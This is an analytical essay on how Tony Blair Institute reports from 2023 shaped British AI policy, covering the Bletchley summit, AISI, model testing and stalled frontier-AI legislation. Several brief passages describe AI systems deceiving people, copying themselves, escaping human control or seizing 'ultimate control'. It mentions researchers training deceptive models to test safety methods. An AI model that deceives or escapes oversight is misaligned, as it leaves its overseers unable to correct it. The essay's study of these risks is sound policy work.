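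### The Bletchley summit and the companies' promises

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to seek agreement with every country on basic principles for AI, regardless of diplomatic relations. They thought an agreement with China was realistic because the Communist Party also wanted AI it could control, though sometimes for very different reasons. The principles would be loose and have no legal force at first. They suggested as a model the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which leading scientists warned of the dangers of nuclear weapons, but with national leaders as the signatories.

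Britain came closest to meeting this request with the summit at Bletchley Park. Ritchie and colleagues report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could host one. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean much less without it.

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It was the first joint statement on these risks by both the United States and China. Russia was absent, so the agreement did not include all countries. The declaration committed its signatories to no specific rules, which is what Macon-Cooney and colleagues had expected of a first step.

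On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies made a more practical agreement to work together on testing new models. China did not join. Countries that distrust one another could agree that AI was dangerous, but cooperating on tests would have meant sharing knowledge about what the models could do.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI. Each promised to assess its models' risks, say what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level and decide in advance what to do if it could not. This went further than anything the companies had promised Britain before, but each company set its own limits and faced no penalty for changing them.

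Agreement among governments was less stable. China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul. In February 2025 it signed the Paris declaration, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. Governments had no legal obligations, so they could decide at each summit whether the wording suited them.

### Labour's promise of a law

In opposition, Labour's Peter Kyle mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for warning of grave dangers and then not legislating. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the aim in its first King's Speech that July but did not commit to a bill in that session. Kyle, who had become technology secretary, said that ministers needed "a sense of humility" towards companies that spent more on innovation than the British state did. Ritchie and colleagues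 suggest that fear of losing American investment was one reason for the delay.

The press reported that Kyle's planned bill would make the Seoul commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an independent public body. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute published its advice on the bill, after consulting people from industry, universities and campaign groups. The institute supported a narrow law for well-resourced developers of the most capable models. Officials would set the technical details, including any thresholds, so that they could change them without a new Act of Parliament.

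TBI had changed its position since 2023. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had wanted their laboratory to become the "brain" of a regulator. In 2024 TBI advised that AISI should be independent in law but have no regulatory role, because companies might stop trusting it if it had one. TBI said a separate regulator "may eventually be needed" but reported disagreement about when. It also wanted British rules to be as consistent as possible with those of both the United States and the EU, a more cautious aim than diverging from Europe.

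TBI was cautious about restrictive rules partly because of the technology of the time. TBI wrote that the models then available posed only limited risks to cyber and national security, so such rules were not yet justified. Less than two years later, AISI was testing models that could take over a simulated company network unaided.

No bill on frontier AI followed under Keir Starmer. Burnham's ministers have spoken more urgently about risk. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the dangers of their own systems (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Four days earlier, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) had described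 the government as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

Ministers began with an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and power companies. On 19 October they tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Ministers would consult industry and settle the details later in secondary legislation, which gets less scrutiny in Parliament.

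Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would do far more, allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order them to test their models and punish those that refused. If a power company relied on an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the law. On this reading, the clause, unlike the June report's threshold, could cover a small model that a hospital depended on but not a much larger one that no essential service used.

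### The argument over access to models

MPs and peers wanted more than this. In September 2026 peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's defences. For example, the state cannot demand access to a model, developers have no general duty to report incidents or show that a model is safe before releasing it, and nobody has the power to halt a release. The MPs recommended closing these gaps and putting a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

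Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI might lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, replied that Parliament could still set conditions for AI sold in Britain.

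Reynolds has a point about British dependence, but the available figures suggest that he may exaggerate the danger. Smith cites a GovAI study which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. They did so in Britain even though it had no law on frontier AI. Even if the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected about four releases in every hundred, some of which were only delayed.

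The figures suggest that modest duties would be unlikely to make companies withhold models from Britain. They are not conclusive, because one withheld model may matter more than ten delayed ones, and a company has more to lose by leaving the EU market than the British one. A duty to report large training runs or serious incidents would burden a company far less than a duty to wait for the state's approval. Britain could have introduced the reporting rule proposed in June 2023 without much of the risk that worries Reynolds.

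In their history for GovAI, Ritchie and colleagues still recommend a regulator similar to the one proposed in the June report. It would be a flexible body that oversees the most advanced AI development and applies broad principles. It could draw on AISI's research without requiring AISI's testers to become enforcers, as TBI had feared they might.

### The United Nations and outright bans

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to use its permanent seat on the UN Security Council to press for a framework or treaty on the most urgent safeguards for AI. This would cover the use of AI in research at laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens and in weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They thought the UN's planned Global Digital Compact was unsuitable for this because it also dealt with less pressing subjects such as internet access.

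In July 2023, a month after the report, Britain held the Security Council's rotating presidency and chaired the council's first meeting on AI. But governments made most of their progress on AI through the broader kind of agreement that Macon-Cooney and colleagues had warned against. The General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in March 2024, and governments adopted the Global Digital Compact that September. Neither is legally binding, and the AI sections of both leave out military uses. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting on AI governance, both of which can spread knowledge but cannot stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

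The June report also named capabilities that governments should consider banning everywhere:

- highly capable agents, meaning AI that acts on its own instead of helping a person to act;
- strategic deception;
- copying itself without human help, as a computer virus does;
- impersonating real people without their permission;
- making biological weapons or deploying nuclear ones.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues asked only for a discussion of the items, which need very different treatment. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make biological weapons by any means, so a further ban would mainly affect companies and individuals. Deception is harder to prohibit, because a developer may train a deceptive model unintentionally and have no reliable way of finding out. Companies now sell agents as their main products, so a general ban on them would be far more disruptive than in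 2023. Narayan's officials are instead preparing for serious incidents in which agents escape human control.

### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

Macon-Cooney and colleagues saw nuclear weapons as a promising subject for an early agreement. The United States and Britain had each promised to keep people in control of decisions to use them, and the report asked both countries to seek the same promise from every nuclear power. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make such decisions. Their agreement was not legally binding and did not include Russia, which has the largest arsenal.

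A promise to keep a human in control of nuclear weapons is easy to make, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. It is also almost impossible to verify, because no state will let a rival inspect the software in its command system. And it does not deal with a more likely danger, that a president with a few minutes to decide will trust an AI system's mistaken warning of an attack. This would not break the promise, because a human would formally be in control throughout.

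Governments have gone further on autonomous weapons. They have discussed limits at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts has worked on a draft text. But the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

Britain will have another chance to seek agreement when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said the Prime Minister had made AI a central focus of that year. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use it to secure a global convention on AI safety. The G20 includes the governments whose consent matters most, those of the United States, China and Russia, but it works by consensus, so any of them could block a convention.

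## How the reports joined AI safety to national capability

In June 2023 Macon-Cooney and colleagues argued that the British state could make AI safe only if it became good at AI itself. They based their proposals for a laboratory, more chips and a regulator on this argument, which let them offer the same programme to people who wanted faster economic growth and to people who feared a catastrophe.

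TBI's staff presented the report on two online forums, with a different emphasis on each. In *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, written for a forum about technological progress, Westgarth described institutions for safe AI as Britain's "real competitive advantage" and promised policies to "supercharge" its AI companies. On a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about human extinction from AI, TBI posted only the passage on Sentinel, titled *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*. One reader there did not agree with everything in the report but called it "by far the most comprehensive set of policy proposals I've seen".

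### How the case changed between February and June

Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave safety little space in the February report, discussing it mainly in a section on international partnerships, between research links with the EU and foreign aid. They claimed that Britain had "an absolute advantage" in AI over every country except the United States and possibly China, and wanted Britain to use this lead to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which AI advanced faster than anyone could oversee it. They also asked for better measures of AI progress, "even against speculative concerns", but did not name the concerns.

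The June report was much more specific. It listed six kinds of risk: technical faults (such as biased hiring software), ethical problems (such as loss of privacy), disinformation, economic damage, misuse by criminals or hostile states, and existential risk. It described existential risk as the possibility that AI systems smarter than humans, and poorly aligned with what humans want, might pursue their goals by seizing "ultimate control". The report said the risks differed in likelihood and scale but did not estimate either.

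| | February 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI safety | Part of a section on international partnerships | One of the report's three main themes |
| Dangers | A race to the bottom, abuse by authoritarian states, disruption to jobs | Six kinds, from bias to loss of human control |
| Main reason for sovereign capability | National security and competitiveness | Balancing the power of companies and regulating them |
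| Main proposal for safety | A multilateral scientific effort | A national laboratory that other countries could join |

The June report added safety to the case for national leadership and kept all the earlier reasons. It still warned that Britain might never catch up if it did not move quickly.

### The argument in steps

Macon-Cooney and colleagues did not number their premises, but their argument runs roughly like this:

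1. AI companies compete with one another, and competition pushes them to neglect safety.
2. The state therefore has to regulate and guide them.
3. The state cannot regulate what it neither understands nor can predict.
4. It can gain that understanding only with its own experts and enough computing power to work near the frontier.
5. So safe AI requires a "sovereign, democratically controlled capability".

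The reports' slogan, "regulation is research; research is regulation", implies that regulators will always need experts, because a regulator that learned about AI only once would soon be out of date.

The report also made an economic argument that start-ups would come to Britain because it was a "relatively less regulated" place to build AI, and that a regulator with an unusually good understanding of the technology would keep the light rules effective. Elsewhere, the report promised regulation that "goes well beyond existing proposals", which seems to contradict this. The two promises are compatible if Britain is strict with a few frontier developers and lenient with everyone else, but the report did not say so explicitly.

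The phrase "sovereign capability" can also hide a gap in the argument. The University of Cambridge's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* distinguishes sovereignty over AI infrastructure from sovereignty exercised through governance and security. The five steps support the case for a state that can assess models built by others, but they do not show that Britain needs its own language model, chip firms or rival to OpenAI. Those need separate arguments about money or security of supply.

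### Whether competition makes companies unsafe

Macon-Cooney and colleagues accepted that many of the leading companies had "behaved very responsibly", but thought ministers could not plan on this continuing. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, took a similar view in evidence that September for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He said OpenAI had made an "earnest" effort to test GPT-4 and publish the results, but that the public should not have to rely on companies' tests of their own products. He added that yearly investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade.

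The first premise is most convincing for harms to people who never chose to use the product, including the extreme risks that the June report added. Competition does not always make products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely and still fly safely, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. But a company whose model helps someone make a weapon may lose no customers, because the victims are other people.

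### How much a regulator has to understand

The third premise is too strong. A medicines regulator does not need to be able to discover drugs, because it requires companies to run trials and employs people who can judge them. But it can rely on an agreed method, the randomised trial, and AI had nothing comparable in 2023. A regulator needs more expertise of its own when the tests are still being invented.

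Technical expertise is also only part of what a regulator needs, because knowing what a model can do does not settle what to allow. At the Lords hearing, Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, recalled how Britain had regulated in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and the law followed in 1990, after a report by a committee under Mary Warnock. Hogarth thought this had worked because the public sector had plenty of scientists who understood the technology. Baroness Harding replied that Warnock was a philosopher, and that Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist.

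"Regulation is research" is more defensible than "research is regulation", because a regulator of frontier AI has to keep studying it, but research alone obliges nobody to do anything. Britain has had several years of good research and still has no such regulator. TBI later stopped treating research and regulation as one job. In *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, Margetts, McBride and Mökander (2024) summarised TBI's advice on Labour's planned bill as leaving regulation with each sector.

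### Whether testing models requires training them

A state can test a frontier model without training one, but it needs people who know how to change a finished model. Hogarth told peers that assessing the risk of cyber attacks took expertise in fine-tuning models (training them further for a particular purpose) and in "how one can extend their capabilities". Asking a model questions shows only what it does by default. A criminal might retrain it or connect it to hacking tools, so testers have to try this too.

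Organisations that could never afford to train a model from scratch can still fine-tune an existing one. At the same hearing, Ben Brooks of the London company Stability AI said that his team had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 within days of its release, and that the result was for a time the best open language model in the world.

Testing also takes much less computing power than training. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. If a model uses 200 billion parameters at a time and processes 100 million tokens, the larger budget in AISI's cyber tests, it performs:

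2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 500,000 times as many as one such test. A state could therefore run 5,000 of these tests with 1 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning on the same number of tokens takes about three times as much computing power as a test. Long documents raise the figures for testing and fine-tuning, but both still take far less computing power than training GPT-4 did.

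Some research does require training. To test whether safety training removes deceptive behaviour, for example, scientists may deliberately train a model to deceive and then try to reverse it. They can usually start with an open model. The largest training runs are harder to study from outside the companies that conduct them, and more British chips would not help much unless those companies shared what they knew.

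The fourth premise is right about experts but exaggerates the need for computing power. AISI has tested models without building a frontier model of its own. Its harder problem has been getting access to companies' models, which the state cannot buy the way it buys chips.

### Staying near the frontier without advancing it

A testing laboratory can mostly follow the June report's rule against advancing the frontier, but the methods that reveal an ability sometimes create it. If testers find that better instructions and tools let a model break into a network, its developer may use the same methods to make the model a better programmer. Companies can also train their models for published tests. Keeping the methods and tests secret reduces both problems but makes the laboratory's results harder for outsiders to check.

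The rest of the programme conflicts with the rule more than the laboratory, Sentinel, does. The same report recommended ten times more chips, cheap access to the best models for start-ups to build on, and British leadership in "safe, reliable and cutting-edge AI", and it required only Sentinel to hold back. Britain was probably too small for this to speed up AI progress worldwide by much. But if every medium-sized country followed the same advice, each with its own cautious laboratory and its own drive to catch up, AI would advance faster overall.

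### National leadership and a slowdown

Sentinel's possible role in coordinating a slowdown is in tension with the June report's call to act quickly, before Britain loses its chance to lead. Macon-Cooney and colleagues would answer that a country has to be near the forefront to have any say. They wrote that without Sentinel, Britain might have "no meaningful influence" over the technology's safe development.

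That answer works well for leadership in testing, because every country benefits from knowing when models are becoming dangerous and Britain loses little by sharing the knowledge. It works less well for leadership in building AI, because a country that is behind has particular reason to dislike a freeze, which would keep it behind for as long as it lasted.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* lists fear of dependency and fear of military surprise among the causes of the AI race. Each government would have to slow down without knowing whether its rivals had done the same. In February, Blair and Hague had tried to make ministers more afraid of dependency. Hogarth had predicted an arms race over talent, computing power and data in his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism", which the AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites in its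 work on British policy. He also asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google.

Liz Kendall, a later technology secretary, rejected a pause on these grounds, saying that other nations would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. Joseph Miller, the British director of the campaign group PauseAI, replied that no serious advocate wanted Britain to stop alone. The group wants an international agreement that covers only the most powerful systems. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* adds that a race endangers the leading countries too, because they could lose control of their own military systems.

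If that is right, governments have a shared interest in slowing down and mainly lack a way to check on one another. Reports of large training runs, which Macon-Cooney and colleagues also proposed, would help with that, as would a laboratory that several countries trusted. Those parts of the June report fit well with a slowdown, but its drive for British companies to catch up does not.

### Present harms

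A month before the June report, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi" "dressed up as science". They were responding to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and to the open letter that called for a pause. They wrote that AI was already doing harm and that experts had been saying so for years. In June Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called talk of existential risk a "ghost story" that hijacked the debate about regulation. Both criticisms apply to a programme with Sentinel at its centre, though neither was aimed at TBI.

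*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a forum post that quotes Whittaker, tests whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. It looks at new policies, web searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, charitable funding and the history of environmentalism. These give some reason to think that concern about extinction had not reduced concern about present harms, though none is conclusive. Public attention to both subjects can grow at once, but a small government team has to choose between them. Hogarth told Baroness Harding that his team had put national security first because trying to do everything at once usually achieved nothing.

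Macon-Cooney and colleagues addressed safety as well as national capability. They proposed labels for deepfakes and a database where people could report unfair or unsafe uses of AI in public services. But the database was a small remedy compared with the proposed laboratory, whose funding they compared with DeepMind's £1 billion a year.

Blair took a weaker position on testing in Smith's *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain* (2023), an interview in the technology publication Sifted, than in his own report. The report recommended that companies test their strongest models before governments bought them. Asked in the interview about bias in automated decisions, such as those that pick out benefit claimants for fraud investigations, Blair said "you've got to go with this because of the enormous benefits", and then investigate where bias might arise. Claimants wrongly marked as suspects could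 reasonably ask for these systems to be tested before use too.

### The power of large firms

In *Code Dependency* (2026), Eleanor Shearer, formerly of TBI, and Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute share the June report's worry about powerful companies but distrust its kind of remedy. Writing about Labour's policy, which took up many of the same ideas, they argue that a company's structure and incentives matter more than its nationality. Their example is Babylon Health, a British company that oversold its AI. It promised the NHS large savings from a medical chatbot, but the savings never came.

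They admire AISI's expertise but fear that it could become a provider of "free services (and free PR)" to the companies whose models it tests. They would attach conditions to public support, so a company that used the state's computers or data might have to give the public an ownership stake or release its model openly.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted public researchers so that ministers would not depend on companies' advice. But they asked companies for very little in return for public help. They even suggested rewarding companies with public data for letting Sentinel examine their models, when the state could have required the examination before sharing the data.

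Brooks, whose company released open models, thought that concentrating on the frontier favoured a few firms in California. He told peers that France had put €40 million into open-source AI while Britain was setting up its taskforce. The investor Nathan Benaich also suspected the large companies' motives. In his notes for Air Street Press, he wrote that a licensing system for models would suit firms that compete with open source. He also said nobody had shown how present systems could lead to a "God-like AI" bent on destruction.

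### Too much regulation or too little

On the right, critics worried more about growth. ConservativeHome's *Without China, Sunak cannot hope to regulate Pandora's box* (2023), published eight days after the June report, accused the EU of killing off much of its technology industry and warned Sunak against "strangling" Britain's in its infancy. It opposed a pause because China would not join one.

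Macon-Cooney and colleagues also had a low opinion of European rules and thought a skilled regulator would attract companies. The argument has some merit, since a regulator that understands a product can approve it faster and ask fewer pointless questions, and companies like to know what the rules will be. But an AI company also needs staff, capital, chips and electricity. Cavanaugh and Singer note that British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, and that 80 per cent of the country's data-centre capacity is in London. OpenAI chose London for its first foreign office two weeks after the June report, but it praised the city's talent when it did so. Good regulation probably helps a little, but it cannot make up for expensive power.

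Other critics thought the safety measures far too weak. A contributor to RUSI argued that "true AI sovereignty" means keeping humanity in control of AI, and wanted Britain to lead a ban on superintelligence. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had still not introduced its promised bill, and argued that Britain could not safely use AI for growth without regulating the most advanced systems. The June report had used similar reasoning to argue for a laboratory.

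Macon-Cooney and colleagues allowed for compulsory disclosure and bans, but they made much of this depend on other countries' agreement. Their critics wanted Britain to act before securing that agreement.

### How ministers used the argument after 2023

Ministers have since accepted half of the argument, that the state needs its own experts, and have paid for AISI under three prime ministers. For a long time they said much less about the other half, the danger of competition between companies. When Labour changed the "safety" in AISI's name to "security" in 2025, it chose a word that suggests criminals and hostile states. A company that releases a model too early because it fears a rival is harder to describe as a security threat, especially when ministers want it to invest in Britain.

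The tone changed along with the name. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. According to the New Statesman (2026), he later presented AI to Starmer's cabinet as a solution to the government's problems. *The New AI Action Plan* (Blair and Hague, 2025) welcomed Labour's programme and opened with office productivity, cancer scans and facial recognition for the police. By early 2026 the government had carried out 75 per cent of that plan, according to an audit reported by The Spectator (2026), but it had not introduced its bill on frontier AI.

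Safety and national capability have therefore been compatible when safety measures required little sacrifice and served another purpose. Testing models for cyber risks, for example, protects power stations, gives British researchers work and annoys few companies. The two aims conflicted when safety measures might have reduced investment or access to American models. Burnham's ministers talk about the dangers more openly, but in December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds still rejected a new law partly because Britain might lose that access.

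His reasoning shows a gap in the June report's argument. Macon-Cooney and colleagues expected a state that understood AI to be able to regulate it. Britain now understands frontier models better than most governments do, but its ministers hesitate to regulate them because they depend on the companies that make the models. A British language model would have reduced that dependence only if it had been good enough to replace the American ones.

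Chatham House advised Burnham to look for leverage in alliances as well as national strengths, which is more realistic for a country of Britain's size. A company would find it much harder to avoid tests required by several governments than by one. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had planned for such a coalition around Sentinel, but they expected Britain to build the laboratory first, while it had the chance. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still warning that countries had only "a narrow window" in which to shape AI.

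## How much the reports influenced the Sunak government

By the end of 2023 Sunak's government had opened a safety institute, promised far more computing power and set up an AI taskforce whose chair reported partly to the Prime Minister. Blair and Hague had asked for something like all three, but ministers had settled some of these policies before the reports came out and adopted others afterwards for their own reasons. The public evidence does not show that ministers would have made any major decision differently without the reports. Blair and Hague probably strengthened the case for things that Sunak already wanted to do.

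### The order of events

| Date in 2023 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Government | Sunak creates DSIT |
| 22 February | TBI | Publishes the February report |
| 13 March | Government | Mentions a taskforce on foundation models in an update of foreign and defence policy |
| 15 March | Government | Promises about £900 million for computing in the Budget |
| April | Ian Hogarth | Warns of a race to "God-like" AI in the Financial Times |
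| April | Government | Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-author of the February report, joins DSIT |
| 24 April | Government | Gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May | Government | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | AI researchers and executives | Rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| 7 June | Government | Announces a global summit on AI safety |
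| 12 June | Government | Sunak speaks at London Tech Week |
| 13 June | TBI | Publishes the June report |
| 18 June | Government | Names Hogarth as the taskforce's chair |
| 7 July | Government | Announces the closure of the AI Council |
| 7 September | Government | Renames the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 26 October | Government | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Government | Hosts the Bletchley summit, opens the institute and triples the AIRR's budget |
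| 22 November | Government | Promises another £500 million for AI computing |

The June report came too late to have prompted the summit, which Sunak had announced six days earlier. It also came a day after he set out his strategy in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), where he promised safety research at home, cooperation between countries and better public services through AI. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, which is close to what Macon-Cooney and colleagues hoped Sentinel would achieve.

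By then he was also describing the taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety, though it was originally meant mainly for British capability. The turn towards safety had therefore begun before TBI published its main safety proposal.

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) dated its press release 12 June and described the report as published that day, but its page for the report gives 13 June. The difference matters little, because even if the earlier date is right, Sunak's staff would presumably have finished his speech before they could read the published text. TBI might have sent them a draft, but there is no public record that it did.

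Macon-Cooney and colleagues acknowledged that Sunak had acted before them on some of these issues. In their chapter on international regulation, they wrote that the Prime Minister had "rightly begun this conversation already".

The February report had more time to affect policy, but less than the date of the taskforce's funding, in April, suggests. Ministers first mentioned the taskforce on 13 March, 19 days after the report, in a foreign and defence policy paper. Such papers pass through many departments and usually take months to write. Blair and Hague might have helped to get a sentence into this one, but the AI Council had already been pressing ministers about language models since December.

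### Whether five days were enough to appoint Hogarth

The search for a taskforce chair had begun at least seven weeks before the June report, so Hogarth's appointment five days after the report may not have been the quick response it looks like. In April the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said that ministers would announce a chair in the summer and that Matt Clifford would advise them on the taskforce until then.

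Officials also had to go through Hogarth's many investments, decide which ones posed conflicts of interest and negotiate what he would do about them. The UK government disclosed in a note to its announcement that he had already agreed how to deal with these conflicts. Officials are very unlikely to have chosen him and done all this between a Tuesday and the following Sunday.

The terms show no sign of a late change. Ministers kept the joint reporting line they had promised in April, though they might have removed the Technology Secretary from it if the June report had changed their minds.

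Later that month, Blair said on stage at Chatham House that the taskforce "should report to the Prime Minister", without mentioning the April promise. He may have meant the Prime Minister alone. Either way, the reporting line is the clearest example of a proposal that people could wrongly credit to the June report.

### Shared wording and a minister's praise

Both TBI and the government used the word "sovereign", but another shared phrase suggests that TBI sometimes borrowed from ministers. When the government announced the taskforce in April, it repeatedly promised "safe and reliable" foundation models. Seven weeks later, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to be known for "safe and reliable AI". Neither term is unusual enough to prove copying, and any influence behind the shared wording could have run in either direction.

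Chloe Smith, technology secretary while Michelle Donelan was on maternity leave, made the warmest public statement of any minister. In a video for the Chatham House event, she called Blair and Hague's report "compelling" in its account of AI's promise and of Britain's need to stay at the forefront. The transcript is undated, but she described Hogarth's appointment as recent and Sunak's speech as "earlier this month", so the event took place in the second half of June 2023.

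Her praise is weak evidence of influence. TBI helped organise the event, and she also complimented another speaker, Martha Lane Fox, and Chatham House. She endorsed none of the report's recommendations. The policies she listed were the white paper, the taskforce and the summit, all of which the government had announced before the report came out.

### Nitarshan Rajkumar and the personal links

The strongest evidence of influence is Rajkumar's role in government. He co-wrote the February report with six others, including Phillips, who noted his involvement at the time. Two months later, Rajkumar was advising Donelan. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth wrote that Donelan had recruited Rajkumar and that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on frontier AI safety.

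When Rajkumar left in August 2024, he said he had spent two years creating the AI Safety Institute, the summit, the AI Research Resource "and more". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, said few people deserved more credit for the state's progress in AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* describes him as a co-founder of the institute and a co-creator of the national supercomputing programme.

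One of the people who wrote the February report had a large part in several policies that resemble its recommendations, but this doesn't show that the report caused them. He could have brought the same ideas to DSIT even if TBI had never published anything. The report may have helped him get the job, but Hogarth did not say why Donelan chose him.

It is unclear when Rajkumar began advising the government, which makes it harder to judge which way the influence ran. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar joined DSIT in April 2023, but UKTN reported that Rajkumar had advised the department and its predecessor for two years, which would put his start in the summer of 2022. Both could be true if he began part-time. In that case, he was already advising the government when he helped write the February report, which may partly reflect thinking inside Whitehall.

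Phillips had made the opposite move, from Number 10 to TBI. In his Spectator article that October, he attributed the Bletchley summit to the fears of researchers at AI companies. His explanation deserves some weight because he could easily have credited his own report, published four months earlier.

Hague had a more direct route to the Prime Minister. Sunak had succeeded him as MP for Richmond in Yorkshire in 2015. If Hague persuaded Sunak of anything about AI, he may well have done so in private, before or after either report. Judging his influence by the reports' publication dates would then understate it.

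### Warnings from AI researchers

Sunak explained his interest in safety by citing warnings from the people building AI. He told London Tech Week that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers, and he did not mention Blair, Hague or TBI. When he announced the summit, the government cited a warning that dozens of experts had given the week before, according to Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At the end of October, he gave the same explanation for the AI Safety Institute in his Irish Times article *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it* (Sunak, 2023).

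Sunak, a Conservative, had little to gain from crediting Blair, a former Labour prime minister, so Sunak's silence about the reports is weak evidence that they didn't influence him. But the dates support his account. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he and Smith met the heads of the three leading companies on 24 May to discuss safety and governance. The statement on extinction followed on 30 May, and the summit announcement on 7 June.

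On 13 May LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) quoted Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who had advised Downing Street, as saying that ministers still favoured light regulation even though civil servants had warned them of an existential threat. If he was right, Sunak could have heard the argument from his own staff before he read it in a TBI report.

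### Other people asking for similar things

Two months before the government appointed him chair of the taskforce, Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times that companies racing towards "God-like" AI could, at worst, cause "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", as TIME's *Ian Hogarth* recounts. He told the magazine that spending time with the people who ran AI companies had made him uneasy. Ministers knew his views when they chose him, and his appointment probably did more than the June report to turn the taskforce towards safety. He had also published his essay "AI Nationalism" five years before Blair and Hague asked for sovereign capability.

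The case for buying computers came mainly from the government's own experts on Zoubin Ghahramani's Future of Compute Review. The chancellor confirmed funding in the Budget the month the review came out, according to the Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*. Sunak had commissioned the review when he was chancellor and would probably have acted on it without Blair and Hague's support.

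Other groups had already proposed the rules on computing power. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, asked for tiered access and reports of large training runs, and suggested that those runs might one day need a licence. That summer CLTR presented a paper on regulating frontier models to Sunak's AI advisers and senior DSIT officials, so ministers did not need TBI to pass on CLTR's ideas.

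The June acknowledgements show how much these groups overlapped. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thanked 18 people, eight of whom worked for companies or investors:

- Jess Whittlestone of CLTR, who had signed the response to the compute review;
- Nathan Benaich, who wrote an annual report on AI with Hogarth;
- Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty, who sat on the AI Council that the report wanted to dissolve, and whom the government had quoted in its April announcement of the taskforce;
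- three people from DeepMind, whose chief executive had met Sunak in May;
- Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The list shows that TBI and the government were consulting many of the same people, who would have given both of them similar ideas, though it does not show that everyone on it agreed with the report. Westgarth wrote in *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague* that no other think tank had published anything so broad on the subject. That may well be true, but a broad report is not necessarily original, and TBI's main contribution was probably to collect proposals from specialists and put two famous names on them.

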